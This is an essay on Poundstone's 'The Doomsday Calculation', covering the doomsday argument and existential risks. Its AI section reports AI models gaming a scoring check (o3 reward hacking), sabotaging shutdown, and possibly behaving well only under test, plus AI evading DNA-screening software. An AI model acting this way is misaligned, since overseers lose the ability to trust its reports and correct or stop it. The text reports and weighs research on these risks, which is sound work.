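# William Poundstone on superintelligent AI and other existential risks in The Doomsday Calculation

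## What the doomsday calculation predicts and what it leaves out

*The Doomsday Calculation*, the sixteenth book by the American journalist William Poundstone, is a popular science book about the doomsday argument, the claim that our place in the order of human births is evidence about how many humans will ever live. Little, Brown Spark published it in the United States in June 2019, and Oneworld published it in Britain the same week as *How to Predict Everything*, a title the science writer Timothy Ferris had used twenty years earlier for a *New Yorker* article on the same subject. The physicists Brandon Carter and Holger Bech Nielsen, the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III put forward versions of the doomsday argument in the last decades of the twentieth century. Gott's version, published in *Nature* in 1993, is the basis for the book's best-known estimate,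 a 50 percent chance that humanity will die out within about 760 years.

### A random place in the list of all humans

Poundstone asks readers to imagine a list of every human, past and future, in order of birth. Nobody knows how long the list will be, but half of all the people who will ever live are in its first half. A person's position on the list is their birth rank, which is about 100 billion for anyone alive now.

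Turning the list into a forecast requires one assumption, called self-sampling. In *The Doomsday Calculation: FAQ*, his online introduction to the book, Poundstone describes this as regarding oneself as a random human out of all those who have existed or will exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it more carefully in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), where he says that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the set from which one treats oneself as drawn, and in Poundstone's calculation it is all humans.

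The choice of whom to count matters because a wider class pushes the predicted end further off. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* lists this choice first among the standard objections, since the class could also include Neanderthals, or intelligent aliens if there are any. Also, if our descendants turn themselves into cyborgs that no longer resemble humans, the last member of the class might die while civilisation is flourishing, and it is unclear whether that should count as doom.

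### From birth rank to 760 years

Gott calls his technique the Copernican method, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. It predicts how long something will last from how long it has already lasted, assuming that we are not observing it at a special moment. He first tried it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit fell at a random point in the Wall's history, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. Between a quarter and three quarters of that history would then have passed, so the Wall's future would be between a third and three times as long as its past. Gott therefore gave even odds that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

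The same reasoning works for births. Let *n* be the number of births so far and *N* the number there will ever be. Under self-sampling, the fraction *n*/*N* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The *N* − *n* future births are fewer than *k* times the past births exactly when *n*/*N* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). The chance of that is 1 − 1/(1 + *k*), or *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, there is a 50% chance that fewer people are still to be born than have been born already.

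In his Vox essay *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, Poundstone (2019) cites demographers' estimate of about 100 billion past births and a current rate of about 130 million births a year. At that rate, another 100 billion births would take 769 years, which Poundstone gives as about 760. That figure is only the midpoint of the curve of probabilities that the formula yields.

| Years from now | Further births | *k* | Chance that humanity has ended by then |
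|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 billion | 0.026 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 13 billion | 0.13 | 11.5% |
| 256 | 33 billion | 1/3 | 25% |
| 769 | 100 billion | 1 | 50% |
| 2,300 | 300 billion | 3 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 3.9 trillion | 39 | 97.5% |

The top row probably explains an alarming line in the British publisher's description of *How to Predict Everything*. According to the blurb, people dispute the right way to use the formula, and on some views humanity may have only "twenty years left". Gott usually states his forecasts as 95% ranges, which run from 1/39 of the past to 39 times the past. One thirty-ninth of 100 billion births is about 2.6 billion, or a little under twenty years' worth. The 20-year and 760-year figures therefore come from the same formula with the same inputs, and don't require a dispute over how to use it. But twenty years is the bottom of the range, and on this calculation the chance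 of extinction before then is only one in forty.

Other headline numbers come from similar calculations. An extract from a review on RealClearBooks, *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* (2019), mentions estimates of "as little as 12 years", and BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct In The Next 760 Years* gives Gott's 1993 range as 12 to 18,000 years. The lower bound falls to just under 12 years at today's birth rate if one assumes 60 billion past births, a figure Bostrom has used. The figure in the title of Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (2026) matches the point by which the chance of extinction reaches 95%, using the magazine's newer estimates of 117 billion past births and 132 million births a year. Those estimates also move the midpoint from about 770 years to nearly 890.

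Counting births instead of years changes the result far more than any of this. Gott has also done the calculation in years. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 200,000 years old, so his 95% range for its future is 5,100 to 7.8 million years, and the chance of extinction in the next century comes out at 0.05%. Counting births gives 11.5%, about 230 times higher. Poundstone prefers births because population has exploded in the past few millennia, so a random human is much more likely to live in a crowded period such as the present than in a random year. That follows if one accepts self-sampling, which samples people rather than dates. Still, nearly all the alarm in the doomsday argument comes from counting births, and a reader who rejects self-sampling has no reason to count that way.

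Converting births into years also requires a guess about future population. In *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom considers a case in which population levels off at 12 billion and people live to about 80. Gott's reasoning then gives a 75% chance that humanity ends within 1,200 years. If population falls steeply, or people live much longer, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years. Poundstone credits Nielsen with the point that a sharp drop in the birth rate could postpone doomsday, but adds that this is hardly cheering, since the drop might follow a global catastrophe that left only a handful of survivors.

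### How Poundstone came round

In the Vox essay, Poundstone recalls that he first thought the doomsday calculation absurd, because a prediction ought to rest on data and not on mathematics alone. He also quotes the physicist Eric J. Lerner, who dismissed it as "pseudo-science, a mere manipulation of numbers". In the FAQ, Poundstone says it first struck him as "completely nuts", a classic paradox with a conclusion so wild that there had to be a mistake somewhere. He now believes that Gott's version contains no error and writes that, given its modest assumptions, its predictions are valid statements of probability.

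Leon (2020), who reviewed the book for the bookseller NHBS, counts twelve common refutations that Poundstone sets out and then rejects. In 1993 Gott gave ranges for the remaining runs of 44 New York stage shows, and all 37 that had closed by the time his 2001 book went to press had closed within them. This record supports his method less than it seems to, because the ranges were wide. The range for *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years. Poundstone himself, in a blog post for publication day, *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), calls Gott's limits "rather wide".

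Poundstone's claim is also milder than the title *The Doomsday Calculation* suggests. He says that 760 years is his "standard answer" when people ask how long we have, and that he is surprised how often they are relieved, since the date is too far off to affect anyone they know.

### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves read Ferris's article in 1999 and set out to find the flaw in Gott's reasoning. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) tests the method on cases where the answer is already known. Suppose you wake in a locked room beside a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and it reads 20. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance that you have ten minutes or more, when you have exactly ten. If you meet a woman on her fiftieth birthday, the rule gives her an even chance of living past 100.

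Caves traces the trouble to the step where you learn the age. If you know that something is under way but have no idea when it began, you can treat yourself as equally likely to be at any point in its life, and Gott's fractions then hold whatever its lifespan. But the fractions alone predict nothing, because a forecast in years requires an age. Once you learn the age, the correct procedure is to take the prior probability, which is the probability you gave to each duration before learning the age, rule out the durations that are now too short, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The Copernican principle no longer plays any part, and the forecast depends entirely on the prior.

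One particular prior reproduces Gott's numbers. It makes the probability of a total duration *T* proportional to 1/*T*², and it has no built-in time scale, so no duration is treated as the natural one. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that Gott's rule is the best one available when no time scale can be found, but argues that one nearly always can. Dogs, for example, have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of six dogs over ten years old, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six were dead. Leon reports that the book presents the same objection, that the method works only for processes with no characteristic duration and most real processes have one.

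The usual reply is that the dog example does not apply, because the method assumes we do not know how long such things last. We have seen many dogs die, but we have never seen a technological species end, and Gott has said that his rule is most useful for things like the human race, for which no actuarial data exist. An outsider could also have come across the kennel before the dog was born or after it died, so finding the dog alive is slight evidence that it is long-lived. Caves's corrected calculation accounts for this, among other things. The same reasoning does not apply to humanity, because no human could have a birth rank outside human history. Whether our existence is itself evidence for a large human race is a separate dispute. Scientific American lists the idea that it is, called the self-indication assumption, among the rebuttals to the doomsday argument.

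The reply defends the arithmetic but limits where it applies, because we can know of no standard lifespan for civilisations and still have other relevant information. Bostrom gives the example of a gang member whose gang has loaded its truck with explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. He would be foolish to forecast the monument's future from its age. Bostrom argues that Gott can save the method only by restricting it to cases where we lack other relevant information, and that we have plenty about the human future. Caves makes a similar point at the end of his first paper, where he says that our survival probably depends on what we do now. So Poundstone's claim that Gott's predictions are valid is best read as meaning that they give reasonable odds to someone who knows the birth count but nothing else about humanity's prospects. The Carter–Leslie version doesn't have this restriction,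 because it starts with an estimate of the risks and then adjusts it for birth rank.

### A date without a cause

In the Vox essay, Poundstone writes that the calculation "doesn't tell what's going to kill us" and gives only the date, "very, very approximately". The inputs are a count of past births and a current birth rate, so the calculation would give the same 760 years for a world with the same population and no nuclear weapons.

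He nevertheless thinks the result fits what we know of the dangers. In the FAQ, he writes that doomsday predictions are "not actually that shocking", and that anyone who thinks seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may feel that even odds of lasting another 760 years are pretty good. He does not rank the four threats there or put a number on any of them. The formula uses only birth rank, and gives about one chance in 770 of extinction in the coming year and 11.5% over the coming century. Judging whether those odds are grim or generous requires evidence about how likely each of the four threats is to end the human race.

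## Superintelligent AI as a cause of doomsday

Poundstone discusses AI in the closing section of the book, according to Antick Musings' *The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone* (2023), a blog review that calls him "clear and precise" on what various people say and fear. They mostly fear superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. A student of nuclear war can look up past crises, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone judging its risk has to start from an argument. Most of that argument comes from Bostrom.

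### The singularity

On page 207 of *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone traces the idea of a technological singularity to the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. He calls the singularity, in their sense, "the ultimate black swan event", meaning a momentous event that nothing in past experience points to. He quotes their description of it as a point "beyond which human affairs…could not continue" and adds that it "could be another name for doomsday".

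The ellipsis omits an important qualification. In his 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam wrote that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. Farming ended human affairs as hunter-gatherers knew them, but the population grew. Ulam's singularity is a limit on forecasting, and extinction is only one possible outcome beyond it. Poundstone's "could be" only just allows for this.

He returns to the word in the last lines of *The Doomsday Calculation*, where he calls the singularity "a boundary of the reference class", a phrase that would also cover a flourishing civilisation of cyborgs. His final sentence is "We are about to discover the truth of how special we are." This is hard to reconcile with the Copernican assumption that our moment isn't special, since someone who expects superintelligence in their own lifetime thinks this is about the most special moment there has ever been.

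In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom finds little use for the word "singularity" and lists it among the "miscellaneous notions" that the book is not about.

AI also matters to an earlier part of Poundstone's book, on Bostrom's simulation argument. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run them do so, or we are almost certainly living in one. The last possibility rests on reasoning much like self-sampling, since if simulated people vastly outnumber the originals, a random person is probably simulated. On page 173 of *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone notes that Bostrom takes strong AI as a given, and suggests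 that the trilemma should perhaps be a "quadrilemma". Strong AI here has to mean machines that can host real minds, because otherwise the simulation would contain no conscious observers. The case for AI as a threat doesn't require this, since a machine with no inner experience could still be dangerous if it planned well enough.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's default outcome

That case begins with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. According to Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, Good realised that a machine as smart as a human might soon make itself smarter again and again, faster than people could keep up. His own paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), starts instead with an ultraintelligent machine, which he defines as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities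 of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

With the definition set that high, the loop follows fairly easily. The doubtful stretch is lower down, between a machine about as good at AI research as people are and one that is far better. Bostrom deals with this stretch in *Superintelligence* using a simple ratio:

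rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Let *I* stand for the machine's intelligence, and suppose the machine does most of the work on itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If each gain makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*². The solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *cI*₀*t*), which goes to infinity at the finite time 1/(*cI*₀). This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although real machines would hit physical limits first. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate.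 Nobody has a theory that establishes which of these curves is right, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

Bostrom argues that we can't count on a machine's goals getting better as it gets smarter. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill doesn't determine which ends a machine has. One objection is that a mind that understood enough would see that some aims are worthless. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts, a machine could know all of them and still not act on them.

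He then points out that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine can't make progress on its task if it is switched off or given a different one. More computing power, energy and raw material nearly always help. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it builds on *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. If they are right, a machine could resist shutdown without anything like a fear of death.

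Bostrom illustrates this with paperclips in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he describes on his website as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth." He imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. A clever person would know when to stop, but this machine converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no ill will, but their bodies contain useful atoms, and they might try to switch it off. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, explains that Bostrom wanted to expose our mistake in tending to imagine such machines as "particularly clever math nerds".

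Limiting the number of paperclips may not solve the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If more checking raises the probability of success even slightly, and the machine's goal puts no value on the resources used, it has a reason to keep building equipment to recount the paperclips. A human manager would stop because, unlike the machine, they care about other things.

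Bostrom combines several arguments in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" The first superintelligence might get so far ahead of its rivals that nobody could stop it. Its goals might have nothing to do with human welfare, and most such goals would give it a reason to take resources that people need to live. Safety tests might not reveal the problem, because a machine smart enough to recognise a test has a reason to behave well until it is too strong for anyone to correct. Bostrom calls this possibility the treacherous turn.

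Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. One audiobook listener, reviewing *The Doomsday Calculation* on Goodreads, summarized the argument as "the default outcome of a society developing AI is catastrophe", which overstates the claim by leaving out "plausible". "Default" here refers to what happens if nobody works out how to control the machine. Bostrom does not think that failure is certain, and Poundstone reports that Bostrom gives humanity about a three-in-four chance of surviving in the long term.

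### Alarm and laughter

Leon sorts the people in Poundstone's AI discussion into those who say we should fear it, those who say we shouldn't, and a third group, including Bostrom, with a more balanced argument. Peter Gelfan, another Goodreads reviewer, describes technology experts whose views range from calling a robot apocalypse the most immediate threat to the human race to laughing at the idea as science fiction. Bostrom fits in the middle because he makes a conditional claim about what happens if nobody solves the control problem, though the alarmed camp gets many of its arguments from him. The people on either side of him tend to drop the condition.

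Readers on Goodreads also mention Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark as prominent voices in the book. Musk told an audience at MIT in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In July 2025, when his company released the model Grok 4, he said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasts the two statements in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* and finds the later one terrifying.

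Alarm about AI and its development have gone together from early on, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* describes how Musk gave money for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. Musk was also discussing a new laboratory, OpenAI, with Sam Altman. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in an interview that their early talks, in 2015, were all about being safer than DeepMind, whose two scientific founders had met at a safety lecture. Anthropic later split from OpenAI because its founders thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough. If Mallaby is right, fear of superintelligence helped to create several of the companies now trying to build it.

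In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares superintelligence to a large asteroid. He argues that governments would probably try to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, while the threat from AI has met with denial, mockery and resignation. The comparison works as a complaint about complacency, but it assumes too much about the size of the risk, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can make a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

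A Scientific American column by Michael Shermer, published two years before Poundstone's book, collects several of the sceptics' replies. One is that AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, and DeepMind had developed an off switch that it called a "big red button". Andrew Ng of the Chinese technology company Baidu said that worrying about the threat from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. Khatchadourian (2015) also mentions Ng's remark in *The Doomsday Invention*, his *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Shermer also cites, thinks the doomsayers mistake the human drive to dominate for a part of intelligence.

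Not all of these replies answer Bostrom's argument. Pinker's works against the robot villains in films, but the paperclip machine has no desire to dominate anyone. Schmidt assumes that the machine would let people reach the switch, which Bostrom disputes. Ng's point was about timing and was fair when he made it.

Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who wants to see human-level AI built, examined Bostrom's case in detail and found that it had some logical foundation. But he objects that Bostrom and his allies show that terrible outcomes are possible, then talk as if they had shown them to be likely. The orthogonality thesis is open to this objection because it covers which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not which ones engineers will produce. Goertzel also thinks that the paperclip problem is specific to machines designed to maximise a reward, but that Bostrom treats it as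 a problem with AI in general.

Poundstone's own position is harder to determine. His FAQ for *The Doomsday Calculation* doesn't single AI out, and none of these reviewers says what he concludes about it. They also disagree about the tone. David Wineberg writes on Goodreads that AI "comes in for a particular thrashing" and that once it writes software on its own "the game is over", though it isn't clear how much of this is Poundstone's view and how much is Wineberg's. The review on RealClearBooks praises Poundstone for arguing persuasively for one point of view and then for its opposite, which may be why readers draw different conclusions from the same pages.

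### The argument in 2025 and 2026

*Antick Musings* accepts that Poundstone reports the worriers fairly, but considers what they fear very far from existing technology. It describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "input-driven tools that generate plausible text", and says that getting from there to a computer that makes its own plans would require a leap that even the doom-mongers have to assume. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, would like to go back in time and give everyone a copy of *Superintelligence*, but he also doesn't count today's language models as true AI.

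The part about planning now looks wrong. Companies run language models as agents, which choose a step, carry it out with ordinary software, look at the result and choose the next step. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research group METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. The length of the tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour. By late 2026, agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still usually start from somebody's request, but their ability to plan came through steady improvement, without the leap the reviewer thought it would need.

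There is also some evidence for Good's loop. In a post quoted in Jabberwocking's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, cutting training time by 1%. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. In Bostrom's terms, this work adds to the optimisation power. It is much weaker evidence about recalcitrance, and people still choose most of the problems and judge the results.

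The evidence on goals is more surprising. In another 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR described asking OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, submitted it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behavior was what the user intended, it answered no every time.

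This example differs somewhat from the paperclip story, in which Bostrom's machine does something terrible by pursuing exactly the bad goal its programmers gave it. Here the instructions were clear enough, and the model could state what the user wanted, but its training had apparently rewarded high scores however it got them. The example counts against the hope that a machine that understands us will do as we ask. It also gives some support to Goertzel, since the trouble seems to come from training that rewards a score.

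*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Palisade Research, 2025) describes a second case relevant to self-preservation. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. The model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs, and in 7 out of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

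Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. Once the researchers specified that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared. This is evidence against the models having something like a will to live. It is a less complete answer to Bostrom, who argued that having a task to finish would be enough to make a machine resist, even without such a will. That is roughly what happened. Still, one clear sentence fixed the problem in the laboratory, so these models are far from being machines that nobody can switch off.

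Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that the distance won't protect us. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sums up their 2025 book as saying that AI companies are trying to build machines that outdo people at every mental task, and that success would wipe out all life on the planet. This claim is much stronger than Bostrom's "plausible". Their reasoning also relies less than his on a programmer writing down the wrong goal. They argue that developers grow modern AI through training and cannot specify what it will end up wanting, so a superintelligence would almost certainly want something incompatible with our survival.

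Some of the replies to them are more about priorities than truth. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader commenting on Aaronson wishes people would stop talking about AI takeovers because the talk distracts from the harm AI does now. It could be a distraction even if the danger is real. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argues that wars and economies are chaotic systems, so no AI could forecast them well enough to carry out an elaborate plan for conquest. This reader grants that AI might wipe out humanity in some other way. Human conquerors have also succeeded without good forecasts.

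The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best current reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an AI would need power to cause extinction, that power is different from intelligence, and that people decide how much power to give a machine. Long before anyone put an AI in charge of something important, it would have to work reliably on low-stakes tasks. A system that took its orders too literally, like the paperclip machine, would fail at that stage. On this view, o3's cheating is an ordinary engineering fault that showed up early, when it could do little harm.

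The weak point is the assumption that people will wait for the proof. OpenAI had already publicly released o3 when METR published its findings. Early failures also help only if they show up, and a model that behaved better whenever it detected a test would pass the early trials without revealing the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to find such faults while they are still small, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect the one that matters to stay hidden until the machine is too powerful to correct. Both sides would expect to see a run of small failures first, each caught in time.

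## Nuclear war, engineered disease and other human-made threats

Unlike superintelligence, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already exist, and the planet is already warming, so researchers can at least estimate how many people each might kill. But Gott's doomsday formula counts births up to the last one, so a disaster that killed almost everybody would not end the count if the survivors went on having children.

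The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to this gap in 1984. He compared world peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of the population and one that kills 100%. He guessed that most people see the biggest moral difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also destroy the whole human future. Jim Holt retells the example in a 2021 New York Review of Books essay on *The Precipice*, a book about extinction risks by Parfit's former student Toby Ord.

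### Nuclear war

In his Goodreads review of *The Doomsday Calculation*, Wineberg describes human-made threats "from nuclear war to unbreathable air on down". A reasonable estimate is that the explosions and firestorms of a full-scale nuclear war would kill 250 million people. Covering the whole Earth in deadly fallout would take an arsenal ten times the present size. According to Holt, Ord calls the common claim that the world has enough nuclear weapons to kill everyone many times over "loose talk". The claim comes from scaling up Hiroshima, where one bomb killed 140,000 people. Today's arsenals have the power of about 200,000 such bombs, which would imply nearly 30 billion deaths. Ord objects that most people don't live as close together as the people of Hiroshima did, and that big modern bombs kill fewer people for their power than small ones.

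Hunger would probably kill far more. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields could rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sun for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one team's estimate that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though the survivors would be poorly placed to deal with anything else that went wrong.

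Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a similar conclusion when his team considered a worse scenario, in which an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he writes that even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the attack would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

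By 2023 one Goodreads reader, Uli Vogel, found Poundstone's book slightly outdated on the nuclear threat. ÓhÉigeartaigh points to growing tension between nuclear powers, more heated talk about using nuclear weapons, and the failure to renew arms treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. These changes make a nuclear war more likely, but they don't mean it would leave no survivors.

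### Engineered disease

Another reader of *The Doomsday Calculation* says Poundstone covers gene editing and the danger that "a highly contagious and dangerous strain" might escape from a laboratory. Natural diseases have never come close to killing everyone. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the diseases Europeans carried to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly every community on Earth and kill or sterilise almost everyone it infected. Vermeer calculates that even a germ with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

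A designer might get around some of these limits. A disease with a long incubation period could infect most of humanity before anyone felt sick, without the warning that a fast-killing illness gives. Vermeer's team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, so they counted engineered pandemics as a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they heard the news, because someone or something would have to find them.

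Isolation might offer less protection against mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop it. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making one, warning that it could spread widely and infect animals and plants as well as people.

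Few people would want to release such a pathogen, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members. Accidents are more common. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) retells a story from Ord's book about a high-security British laboratory that leaked foot-and-mouth virus through a bad pipe. Inspectors let the laboratory reopen, and two weeks later it leaked the virus again.

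COVID-19 appeared a few months after Poundstone's book. Lofthouse called it "more akin to a warning shot" than the kind of catastrophe Ord worries about. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of humanity. About that many people are born every six weeks, so the pandemic hardly affected the birth count. It also made the idea of a laboratory escape more familiar. In June 2025 the organization's advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported that the evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared.

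AI has since made it easier to design biological material. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and the developers of the underlying models had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. But online companies now make DNA to order from sequences that customers upload. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that the companies' screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught most of the rewritten genes. Designing a disease that kills everyone would still be much harder than designing a toxin, and the laboratory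 work remains difficult.

### Climate change

Ivan Izo, also reviewing *The Doomsday Calculation* on Goodreads, lists a runaway greenhouse effect among the obvious threats that the book gives some attention. Heat evaporates water, and the water vapour traps more heat, until the oceans boil away. Something like this probably happened on Venus. It would kill everyone, but Earth's air held far more carbon dioxide in the distant past without triggering it. Ord thinks humans probably couldn't trigger it even if they tried.

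Ordinary warming kills through heat, floods, famine and disease, and could kill a very large number of people, but it is less clear that it could cause extinction. Holt reports Ord's view that even 20°C of warming would leave enough habitable land, fresh water and food for "a miserable remnant of us". Luke Kemp and colleagues objected in 2022 that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one such case, a model in which low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding another 8°C. Kemp's group also argues that warming could make other threats worse. This seems the more likely way for it to contribute to extinction, since food shortages in countries with nuclear weapons would be dangerous at much lower levels of warming.

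Vermeer found one way to make the planet uninhabitable on purpose, which is to release a few hundred megatons of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Nobody could release that much by accident, and anyone doing it deliberately would have to hide an enormous industry from international monitors.

### Physics experiments

The evening before the first atomic test in July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered his colleagues a bet on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and if so, whether it would burn only New Mexico or the whole planet. Leon lists a modern version of this worry, whether physics experiments could destroy the universe, among the questions in the second half of Poundstone's book.

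In 1999 there was a scare about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, a machine built to smash gold nuclei together. As Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reported, the *Sunday Times* ran an article with the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and Brookhaven replied that there was "no chance" of a disaster. The worries were about three possible accidents:

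- A tiny black hole might form and swallow the planet.
- A strangelet, a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks, might convert everything it touched into more of the same.
- If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space in which atoms as we know them couldn't exist. It would grow at close to the speed of light and never stop.

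*Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (Physics Today, 2000) reports that a panel of physicists dismissed all three. Much of the reassurance came from cosmic rays, natural particles that have been producing violent collisions throughout space for billions of years. The argument is that if such collisions could destroy planets, they would have destroyed ours by now.

Kruglinski (2006), in *Doomsday Odds Calculated*, reports that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom were not convinced. *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005) points out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are, because nobody lives on a destroyed planet. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used evidence that didn't depend on our survival, the Earth's age, and applied self-sampling again, this time with a comforting result. If planets were often destroyed, most observers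 would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a given planet less than once in a billion years, and that accelerators add very little to the risk.

ÓhÉigeartaigh still includes "a catastrophic physics accident" among the potential human-made causes of extinction. Like a runaway greenhouse effect, such an accident is very unlikely, but it would leave no survivors.

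### Fewer births, later doomsday

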